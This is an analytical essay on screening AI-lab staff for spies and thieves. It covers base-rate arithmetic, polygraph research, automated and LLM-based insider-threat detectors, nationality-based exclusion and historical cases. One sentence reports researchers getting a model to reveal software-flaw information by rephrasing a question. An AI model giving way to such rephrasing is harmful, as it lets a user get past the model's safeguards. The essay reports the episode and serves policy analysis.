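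The evidence on insiders outside espionage covers more cases but gives less detail about motive. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers roughly 1,100 people, judging by its percentages. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them, or 14 percent, a much smaller share than among spies. Competitors had done so in only 29 cases. Fifty-one of the insiders, under 5 percent, showed signs of being disgruntled, whereas grievance played some part for about 30 percent of Herbig's recent spies.

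The last figure seems to conflict with the basis for one of the tools built around the critical-path model. Shaw describes software that searches employees' messages for anger, blame and a sense of victimhood, based on evidence that these distinguish people who show signs of insider risk from people who are merely unhappy. The two findings may be compatible, since many case records would not mention a grievance even if there was one. But if the Carnegie Mellon count is roughly right, a company that looks for angry employees will miss most thieves and spend its time on people who are unhappy at work but not stealing.

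A Software Engineering Institute comparison of spies and computer saboteurs (2006), which contributed to the critical-path model, found that employers had often ignored or missed rule violations, and that poor control over access had made both crimes easier. PERSEREC's later work also moved away from treating spies as a type of person. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied cases of material taken from the Defense Department between 1985 and 2017.

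Research that Herbig reviews found that insiders who steal or do damage often do so as they leave, even when they leave voluntarily, and this pattern carries over well to AI labs. Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer who resented the terms of his early retirement in 1989, took classified papers on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programs with him and later tried to sell them for $100,000. Li's alleged copying at xAI also came just before he resigned. An employer can't know which of its engineers will be tempted, but it can check what they have downloaded when they give notice, without asking where they were born.

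## Why screening for rare spies flags mostly innocent people

Because spies are rare, even a check that is good at picking them out will flag mostly innocent people. The same arithmetic applies to credit checks, polygraphs, software that scores employees' behavior, and rules about nationality.

A check's sensitivity is the share of malicious people it flags. Its specificity is the share of innocent people it clears. The base rate is how common malicious people are among everyone checked. If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the chance that a flagged person is malicious is

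$$\frac{p \times s}{p \times s + (1-p) \times (1-c)}$$

The top line counts the malicious people who are flagged, and the bottom line counts everyone who is flagged. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show that the chance that a flag is correct falls toward zero as the target gets rarer. Accuracy, meaning how often a check is right, hides this problem. If one person in a hundred is malicious, a check that clears everybody is right 99 percent of the time.

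### Four malicious people among 4,000

In an invented example, a lab has 4,000 staff, four of whom are malicious, and its check catches 80 percent of malicious people and clears 95 percent of innocent ones. On average, the check flags 3.2 of the four malicious people. It also flags 5 percent of the other 3,996, which is about 200 people. So about 1.6 percent of the roughly 203 people flagged are malicious.

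The check is still useful. Before it, each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. Afterward, the chance is about 1 in 63 for a flagged employee and about 1 in 4,700 for a cleared one. That justifies looking more closely at the 203 flagged employees, but it is a terrible reason to dismiss them, since each is more than 98 percent likely to be innocent.

Even if the check caught all four malicious people, the share of flagged people who are malicious would rise only to 2 percent. To make a flagged person as likely to be guilty as innocent, the lab would have to cut the number of people wrongly flagged from 200 to three, which means raising the specificity from 95 percent to about 99.92 percent.

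Nobody knows the real base rate at an AI lab, and it depends on the offense. If one employee in 10,000 is a spy, fewer than two of every thousand people flagged by the same check would be spies. If 2 percent of employees take files to their next job, as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did, about a quarter of the people flagged would be guilty. A lab can therefore reasonably use a check for ordinary commercial theft even if it is far too inaccurate for espionage.

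### Excluding a whole group

Now suppose the lab drops the check and excludes everyone in some group, such as citizens of a particular country. The group makes up a quarter of the staff, or 1,000 people, and its members are five times as likely to be malicious as other employees (this figure is also invented). Excluding the group removes 2.5 expected offenders and about 997 innocent people, and leaves 1.5 expected offenders among the other 3,000 employees.

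That is roughly 400 innocent people for each offender, compared with 62 for the check, which also catches more offenders. A randomly chosen member of the group has a 1 in 400 chance of being malicious. Even if the group's rate were 20 times everyone else's, the chance would be only about 1 in 290.

The lab would also have to fill 1,000 jobs. If the replacements are as trustworthy as the remaining staff, the expected number of offenders among them is 0.5, so the policy cuts the lab's expected total from four to two. This assumes that a foreign service doesn't respond by recruiting people outside the group, but a competent one would.

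So a trait can be linked to spying and still be a poor reason to exclude the people who have it. The trait is still some evidence of risk in this example. If the lab runs its original check on everyone, a flagged member of the group has a 3.9 percent chance of being malicious, compared with 0.8 percent for a flagged non-member. Halving the number of offenders may still be worthwhile, too. But the example can't show whether any real group has a higher rate of offenders, and neither can the files of convicted spies.

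A milder policy would run the check only on the group. That would catch two of the four offenders and flag about 50 innocent people, a better ratio than checking everyone, but it would never check the 1.5 offenders expected outside the group. Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to screen only high-risk patients for cancer. *Polygenic risk scores to stratify cancer screening should predict mortality not incidence* argues that it is better to test everybody if the test does little harm, and that narrower screening becomes more worthwhile as the test gets more harmful and the marker of risk gets more accurate. By that reasoning, a lab should ask all its staff a simple and harmless question, such as whether they have a second job.

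Evidence about an individual is generally a better guide to risk than group membership. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* examines police stops in which officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40 percent of the time. Had they frisked only people with a high individual probability of carrying a weapon, they would have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, and far fewer members of minorities. Employers have a harder task than those officers, because a frisk shows within seconds whether someone is carrying a weapon, but no comparable check shows whether someone will later betray their employer.

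### The polygraph review of 2003

The polygraph is the best-studied test for spies. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) includes polygraphs in its hypothetical vetting for a government AI project. Bigley, a former clearance lawyer, explains that federal law mostly keeps private employers from giving their staff polygraphs, though the government may test employees who need a clearance.

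The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science of polygraph testing with a focus on security screening, particularly at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. The committee found 57 studies good enough to measure accuracy. All of them tested people about specific incidents, usually a mock crime that some participants had committed, and only four added the kind of general questions that screeners ask. The committee found one relevant field study of pre-employment tests, and it was flawed.

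The committee concluded from the 57 studies that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested haven't trained to beat them. It expected screening to be less accurate because the questions are more ambiguous. An employee knows whether they took a file home yesterday, but may not know whether once grumbling about work to a spouse counts as revealing classified information.

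The committee also reported evidence that truthful people may react as examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe them guilty. A frightened gay applicant in 1955 could have failed for that reason, and so could an engineer today whose examiner already distrusts him because of his nationality. Trained spies, however, may learn to pass. Ana Montes had practiced in Cuba for her polygraph, so the test may be worst at detecting the people a lab most wants to catch.

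The committee calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. On this index, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller nine times out of ten. The committee thought this was better than real polygraph screening could achieve. An agency can choose how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails, so there are two sets of results. The last row is calculated from the others.

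| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The committee ran the same calculation for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and found that between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed the polygraph would be guilty. A detective who has found the polygraph useful for years can therefore be wrong to recommend it for screening a workforce.

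National Research Council members suspected that agencies were using lenient thresholds for polygraph tests. The Pentagon had reported that only 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or gave substantive information. A lenient threshold flags fewer innocent employees, but it also makes passing very weak evidence that someone isn't a spy. In the lenient column of the council's table, someone who passes has about a 1 in 1,245 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 for someone who never took the test. Yet the committee found that many security officials believed passing clears a person. It judged that the FBI's Robert Hanssen could have taken three such tests in 15 years and probably would have passed them before doing considerable damage.

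The committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening" in federal agencies. In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen people without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Most intelligence agencies continued this kind of screening.

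### Research and practice since then

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the later studies and found that their quality had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. (The comparison question technique is the most common format. The examiner compares reactions to the questions that matter with reactions to other questions designed to make most people uneasy.)

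Supporters of the test read the evidence differently. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, pooled 138 datasets and concluded that the test can be accurate and that laboratory results carry over to real cases. They also said that problems within the polygraph profession lower its accuracy in the field. Handler worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology. Some supporters put the accuracy at 90 percent or better. But even if the test caught 90 percent of spies and cleared 90 percent of innocent people, in the committee's example of 10,000 employees it would flag nine spies and 999 innocent people, so more than 99 percent of those who failed would be innocent.

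Agencies have lately turned to polygraphs to find leakers. In 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was testing employees who might have talked to the press, and the Homeland Security and Defense departments were doing something similar, according to NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) described tests on some of the highest-ranking officers in the US military, in an investigation of leaks about weapons stockpiles. When a leak is known and only a few people could be responsible, the base rate is much higher and the examiner can ask specific questions, so a much smaller share of the people flagged are likely to be innocent. If the agency tests thousands of people who never saw the leaked information, most of those flagged are again likely to be innocent.

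### Deterrence, admissions and the price of a stolen model

Defenders of screening can accept all of this. In an article listed by the Federation of American Scientists, Vance MacLaren argued that polygraph screening makes "a valuable contribution to the maintenance of national security". A test may deter people even if it never detects a lie, and it also prompts confessions. One man told Federal News Network that it "gets people to cough up details about their lives".

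The National Research Council thought such effects were likely but found no direct scientific evidence of their size. The effects depend on people believing that the polygraph works, and the committee knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when it does work than when they only think it does. An admission is useful however an examiner obtains it, but a benefit that depends on employees not knowing the research seems unreliable at an AI lab.

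Screening can deter honest people too. In 1999, senior scientists and engineers at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, predicted that polygraph testing would make national security worse. At one point, several hundred CIA officers had unresolved polygraph results, and some were in effect suspended for years. A later commission on FBI security called the effect on morale "devastating".

A better reply to the arithmetic is that missing a thief and flagging an innocent person do different amounts of harm. In the invented lab there are 62 false alarms for each malicious person flagged, so the check is worthwhile if stopping one thief prevents more harm than 62 false alarms cause. If a false alarm means an hour with a security officer, the check is obviously worthwhile. If it means an engineer loses their job, the lab has to estimate both losses in dollars. If a stolen model costs the lab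 $200 million, roughly what RAND reported for training Gemini Ultra, the check breaks even when each wrongful dismissal costs about $3 million. Excluding the group breaks even at about $500,000 because it affects many more innocent people for each offender.

These calculations make the lab's case look stronger than it is, because they assume that every malicious employee would have succeeded, that dismissal prevents the theft, and that nothing cheaper would. On the other hand, a model that could help somebody build a weapon might be worth far more than its training cost. The method would then make almost any number of false alarms look acceptable, which should make people uneasy about it. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes a similar dispute over criminal evidence, in which the legal scholar E.K. Cheng argues that courts should also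 keep each innocent person's risk of conviction acceptably low, whatever the total benefit. Losing access to a file is much milder than prison, so a lab can restrict access on weaker evidence than a court needs to convict, but losing a career is closer to prison in severity.

### How a second check changes the numbers

The lab can do much better if it treats a flag as a reason to check again. Suppose it has a second check that is as accurate as the first and independent of it, meaning the two don't tend to make mistakes about the same people.

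| 4,000 staff, 4 malicious | Malicious people caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 3.2 | 200 | 1.6% |
| Two checks, failing both | 2.6 | 10 | 20% |
| Two checks, failing either | 3.8 | 390 | 1% |
| Excluding the group | 2.5 | 997 | 0.25% |

Requiring people to fail both checks cuts the false alarms from 200 to 10 but misses more malicious people. Flagging anyone who fails either check catches more malicious people but also more innocent ones. A lab that copied the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4 and rejected anyone who failed even one could therefore reject many innocent people. If each guideline wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent people, independently of the others, together they would flag 49 percent.

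Doctors screen for breast cancer this way, giving many women a cheap mammogram and doing a biopsy only on the few whose scans look suspicious. The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they use polygraphs at all, use a failed test only to trigger a detailed investigation. But it did not know of a more accurate test that could follow the polygraph as a biopsy follows a mammogram. At the Energy Department, investigations after failed tests almost always cleared employees who had not confessed.

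It is hard to find a second check whose errors are independent of the first. Someone who fails a polygraph out of nerves may also seem shifty in an interview, in which case the interview repeats the mistake and makes everyone more confident in it. *Lie Detection*, a review of the methods psychologists have studied, finds that people can barely spot lies from nonverbal cues. A record of what the employee downloaded is a much better second check, because it doesn't depend on how nervous the person is.

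Two-stage screening works for detecting theft but does little to predict it, because such records only help with things that have already happened, just as a biopsy can only find a tumor that is already there. If a lab flags an applicant because he might be recruited in three years, a second check has nothing to find yet. Even a thorough investigator will come back with the same debts or relatives abroad that raised the flag.

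### Automated risk scores

Software that monitors employees' behavior has the same problem every day instead of once. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that harmless activity is so much more common than malicious activity that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than an analyst can handle.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models on 385 computer logs, four of which showed an insider threat. Both models found all four, but GPT-4o also flagged 44.5 percent of the harmless logs, so only about one in 43 of its flags was correct. Claude Sonnet 3.7 flagged slightly more than 10 percent of the harmless logs. Newer models may well do better, but the test was easy in one respect, because malicious logs were relatively common, at about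 1 percent of the total. If one log in 1,000 were malicious, a model that caught every threat and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless logs would be correct in only about 1 percent of its flags.

A model's overall score can hide how many innocent people it flags. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test built on simulated company records, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on F1 for their final verdicts. F1 is a common measure that combines how many threats a model catches with how often its accusations are right. Before reaching those verdicts, DeepSeek had picked out three people for closer review, while Llama had picked out 41, including 81 percent of the innocent employees used to measure false alarms. A company that bought such software based on its F1 score could end up investigating most of its employees.

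Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more insiders. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of log and caught 81 percent of the insiders in a standard test dataset. About 58 percent of the people it flagged were guilty, but that share would probably be lower at real companies, which have far fewer insiders than the dataset. The system still produced about six false alarms a day. Another method in the same comparison produced fewer than one every two days but caught almost nobody.

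The Pentagon has been cautious, at least in public, about how far to use AI in vetting. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate staff trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After a reporter asked about the tools, the agency that vets clearance holders said its work on modernizing the polygraph did not involve generative AI or the coding of facial expressions. The Pentagon does plan to have computers screen the academics it funds for foreign ties, because two overseers could not keep up with 27,000 research awards. David Cattler, who led the vetting agency until September 2025, said in Sternstein's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) that such tools should support human analysts, who can judge context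 and intent. This kind of two-stage screening works only if there are enough analysts to do the second stage properly.

Software can also build in a second check by flagging an employee only after two suspicious interactions. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models this rule on a network containing decoy files that nobody needs for their job. Curious or clumsy people may open a decoy once. If they never reopen it, a network with a single decoy raises no false alarms, but it catches a thief only if the thief opens that decoy twice.

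## Foreign nationality and family ties as grounds for exclusion

Proposals to keep a group out of AI labs most often target foreigners, especially Chinese nationals. But "foreign" can refer to at least four different facts about a person, and for many people only one of these is true.

Four hypothetical engineers show the differences between foreign citizenship, foreign ethnicity, having a relative within a foreign government's reach, and personal dealings with that government. The first is a Chinese citizen whose whole family moved to Toronto years ago. The second has Chinese great-grandparents, but she and her parents grew up in Ohio and she speaks no Mandarin. The third came from Shanghai, became an American citizen, and phones her mother there every Sunday. The fourth has no Chinese ancestry or relatives, but he receives a monthly fee from a Chinese state laboratory and hasn't told his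 employer. A rule against Chinese nationals would exclude only the first, who is probably a safer hire than the fourth.

### Citizenship

The best argument for weighing citizenship is that a state can give its citizens orders. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and assist the state's intelligence work. Foreign citizens can also go home, where American courts can't reach them. And citizenship is easy to check, which matters to a company that hires thousands of people.

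A Chinese intelligence officer can't arrest an engineer in San Francisco for refusing to help, though. To enforce an order, the officer needs something the engineer wants to protect, such as a parent, a flat in Hangzhou or the freedom to visit. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so an engineer who becomes an American citizen loses her Chinese citizenship, but she can still be pressured in the same ways.

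US prosecutors say Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up private information about the kingdom's critics. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, allegedly viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts, and flew home as soon as Twitter confronted him. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, took a luxury watch and about $300,000, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. A citizens-only rule would have excluded Alzabarah, who allegedly viewed far more accounts, but not Abouammo.

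### Ethnicity

FBI counterintelligence officers long said that Chinese intelligence services prefer to approach people of Chinese descent and appeal to a duty to help the ancestral country. The strongest argument for considering ethnicity in vetting is that, if the officers were right, it predicts whom those services will approach.

The Pentagon's lawyers made the same argument about the KGB and gay people in the *High Tech Gays* case, and it has the same gap, because being targeted doesn't mean a person will give in. Chinese services also target people who are not of Chinese descent. Gregg Bergersen, James Fondren and Benjamin Bishop all passed information to Chinese contacts, and none had Chinese ancestry.

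Ethnicity also adds no information about risk once an employer knows a person's nationality, family ties and dealings with foreign governments. If the engineer from Ohio has none of these links to China, having Chinese great-grandparents does not make her more likely to steal.

Investigators who weigh ethnicity tend to accuse people on thinner evidence. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a 2018 article by the lawyer Andrew Kim, examined prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. About one in five defendants of Asian descent were not convicted of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names. Kim had to guess ethnicity from names, and a dropped charge doesn't prove innocence. Still, the gap is what we would expect if prosecutors needed less evidence to charge an Asian defendant.

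### Relatives within a government's reach

Governments do put pressure on people through their families. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son, whom Beijing wanted on corruption charges, to return. A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men in 2023 for their parts in the campaign. The campaign was not meant to make the son steal anything, but a government willing to do this to recover a fugitive might also do it to obtain a leading AI model.

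The Bulwark makes a much larger claim, that Beijing began coercing "tens of thousands of Chinese students, tourists, and businesspeople" into helping its spies. That number is hard to check, and the help could range from answering questions after a trip to copying a design.

Coercion of any kind was the main motive for only five of the 209 American spies in the Pentagon's file, and all five began spying before 1980. These figures are less reassuring about foreign citizens, because the file covers only US citizens and foreign citizens are more likely to have close family abroad. But neither Ding's trial nor the charge against Alfozan rested on a threat to anyone's relatives.

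People can't choose or give up their relatives as they can other ties. An adjudicator applying SEAD 4 can at least ask who the relatives are, what work they do, how close they are to the applicant and which government they live under, and can weigh the answers against the applicant's roots in the United States. These details matter because "family in China" could mean a retired schoolteacher in Chengdu or a colonel in Chinese military intelligence. A lab can ask the same questions but is far less able to check the answers.

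As with blackmail, an employee who expects to lose her job for having a mother in danger will not report the threat.

### A person's own dealings with a foreign government

The case for weighing dealings is the strongest of the four. Since 2008 the Chinese government has run talent programs that offer scientists abroad money, laboratories and titles for full-time or part-time work in China. Thousand Talents was the best known, and Qiming is among its successors. A Senate investigation in 2019 found contracts that required secrecy and gave Chinese institutions rights to the work. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that such programs have turned staff inside American firms into "conduits for trade secrets", and wants the government to prevent thefts instead of investigating them afterward. Ding applied to a program of this kind while still at Google.

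Many scientists joined these programs openly, when American universities were encouraging ties with China, and most of their research was intended for publication. So a contract with a Chinese university or a job offer from a Saudi royal does not by itself show that someone is a thief.

But the person chose the contract, knows about it, and can disclose or end it. An employer can ask everybody about such contracts without asking about anyone's origins, and a false answer is itself evidence. The contract is also the only tie that identifies the engineer who receives the monthly fee.

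### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came from China to MIT in 1935 and within ten years was one of the leading rocket scientists in the United States. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, held a clearance during the Second World War, and went to Germany for the US military in 1945 to question captured engineers, including Wernher von Braun. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

The government withdrew Qian's clearance in June 1950 because the FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist Party cell in the late 1930s. Qian had gone to social gatherings with party members, but he denied joining the party. Iris Chang's biography of him, *Thread of the Silkworm*, found no conclusive proof that he had joined.

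Shut out of his field, Qian prepared to go back to China. Officials seized his papers and locked him up for two weeks. The immigration service ordered him deported as a Communist, but other officials barred him from leaving for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955, during talks over Americans held in China, the United States let him go. From 1956 he led China's missile research, and in 1966 China test-fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

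Qian worked on American weapons for as long as the government let him, and on Chinese ones only after it had stopped him and deported him, so his later career doesn't prove that he was a risk all along. He might have gone home anyway, as many Chinese scientists did after 1949. China's first missiles copied a Soviet design, so nobody can say how many years he saved the program.

Officials suspected Qian because of his friends and beliefs in the 1930s. His citizenship mattered later because it allowed the government to deport him, whereas Americans who lost their clearances in 1950 generally stayed in the country. Qian still had his knowledge of rockets after officials took away his access to secrets. Similarly, a researcher dismissed from an AI lab still remembers which training methods worked.

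### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, who worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos, came from Taiwan and had been an American citizen since 1974. In the mid-1990s US officials concluded that China had obtained information about the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. An Energy Department inquiry settled on Los Alamos as the source and on Lee as the main suspect, although many people elsewhere also had the information.

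Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, later said that Lee's ethnicity was a major reason investigators picked him. Senior officials denied this. There were other grounds for asking questions. In 1982 Lee had telephoned a scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying for China, and he had not reported all his contacts with Chinese weapons scientists.

Los Alamos National Laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee in March 1999. That December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, none of which accused him of giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case then collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a single count. Judge James Parker apologized to him from the bench and said that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation". In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6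 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him.

That single count was serious. Lee had moved weapons codes from a secure network to an open one and copied them onto portable tapes, several of which investigators never found. He started in 1993, and nobody noticed until agents searched his office computer in 1999. Counterintelligence officers spent years on a theft he may have had nothing to do with, while evidence of the misconduct they could prove was in the computer records. An alarm on large transfers out of the secure network would have caught it six years earlier, and would have worked equally well for employees of any national origin.

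### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to focus Justice Department efforts on Chinese economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department never published a complete list of cases. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao compiled one for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, published in MIT Technology Review in December 2021, less than three months before the program ended.

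| China Initiative, to late 2021 | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Cases | 77 |
| Defendants | about 150 |
| Defendants of Chinese heritage | nearly 90% |
| Defendants who pleaded guilty or lost at trial | about a quarter |
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 |
| Cases about "research integrity" | 23 |

The share of convictions is low partly because many defendants, including military hackers, live in China, where American police will probably never arrest them. The last two rows are more damaging to the program. Prosecutors brought more cases about research integrity than about the economic espionage that Sessions had promised to fight. The research integrity cases were mostly against professors accused of omitting Chinese positions or money from grant and visa forms.

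Several of the research cases ended in dismissal or acquittal. The government charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, after learning from the Energy Department that his grant application had not required the disclosures he was accused of omitting. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a first trial ended without a verdict.

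The program's defenders could point to real cases of economic espionage. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting its engineers to give talks in China, and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Xiaorong You, a chemist, took secret formulas for the coatings inside drink cans from her employers and applied to Thousand Talents with a plan to use them. She was sentenced to 14 years. The Justice Department said that it alleged a benefit to the Chinese state in about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions, and that about 60 percent of trade-secret cases had some link to China.

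These percentages are a good reason to assign more investigators to China. They are very weak evidence of whether a particular Chinese engineer is a spy, because nearly all Chinese engineers could be honest even if every spy worked for China.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the program in February 2022. He said prosecutors had acted out of genuine concern for national security, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He promised to keep prosecuting Chinese espionage under a broader strategy.

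Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was one of the few researchers convicted by a jury. He had lied to investigators about a Thousand Talents contract worth up to $50,000 a month. The evidence was the contract, some payments and his false statement, and none of it depended on his ancestry. In 2025 he took a professorship in Shenzhen.

The initiative also shows that judging people by their dealings can go badly wrong. Chen and Hu had dealings with Chinese institutions, and prosecutors treated an incomplete form as a sign of something worse. A lab that uses dealings as a criterion has to tell employees in advance exactly what they must declare, and must not treat failing to declare a lecture in Beijing as seriously as stealing a file.

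### Deemed exports and substantive contacts

US export law already restricts what some foreign staff may see. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A company may therefore need a license before an American employee shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same US office.

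A foreign person here means someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or asylee. The rule would therefore not have restricted Alfozan, who had obtained a green card, according to the Washington Post article *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026).

For most foreign staff, the rule is more a nuisance than a barrier. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one named person. The government examines that person's resume, and they must stay away from the controlled work until it decides. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a separate and stricter set of rules for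 military technology, the government's policy is to refuse all licenses for Chinese nationals.

These rules are hard to apply to AI models, which can produce controlled information that nobody had written down. An engineer who asks an unreleased model about chemical weapons to test it can't know beforehand whether the answer will count as a military secret. Just Security proposes excluding certain foreign employees from such tests while letting them keep their general access to models.

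ITAR also contains a test based mainly on conduct. Under Section 126.18, which applies to approved foreign companies with staff of several nationalities, nationality alone does not bar anyone from access. The company must either rely on a clearance from its own government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. These contacts include regular travel there, continuing business or financial ties, contact with the country's agents or nationals, and other acts that suggest a risk of diversion. An employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk unless the US government decides otherwise.

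This test is a large improvement on screening by nationality, because a Chinese-born engineer with no continuing ties passes and an American paid by a Chinese ministry doesn't. But contact with "nationals" includes a phone call to a parent, and regular travel includes going home for the new year. Read literally, the test would make family a ground for exclusion again, with a presumption of guilt. A lab that adopts it should distinguish contact with a government, or with businesses and institutions acting for one, from ordinary contact with relatives.

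### The letter of June 12, 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off an AI lab's foreign staff from its two newest models without considering their contacts, their conduct or even which country they came from. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order covering the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company needed a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to them, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered its own foreign employees.

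Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The government had not accused any employee of anything. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes media reports that Amazon researchers had found they could get Fable to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and had taken this to the White House. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could also find them. According to Reuters, the reason Lutnick gave in the letter was the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. That might justify keeping the models from customers in those countries, but it hardly explains why a Canadian researcher in San Francisco had to stop using a model she may have helped build.

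The order's legal basis also surprised lawyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. The firm thought the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but called a license requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country, "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A congressional letter of June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), questioned what the order meant for the rest of the industry.

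Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, he lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. On June 30, he withdrew the requirement for both models, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore been barred from Mythos for two weeks and from Fable for 18 days.

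The interruption lasted only two and a half weeks, and the company's other models stayed available. But the order showed foreign researchers across the industry that they could lose access on a Friday afternoon for reasons that had nothing to do with them. This may not have been entirely accidental. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a presidential order that June after companies objected.

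### The debate after the OpenAI arrest

Alfozan's arrest in October turned this into a public argument. Palmer Luckey, head of the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, again argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. In Maguire's view, according to the Washington Post article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". Later that month, Casiano's *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (2026) reported on advocacy groups that described foreign nationals at AI companies as a security threat.

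Maguire is right that the labs have been naive about some things, such as who could get into OpenAI's executive conference room. But better control of access to that room would have protected against a recorder planted by anyone, while hiring only citizens would not have stopped a citizen from planting one.

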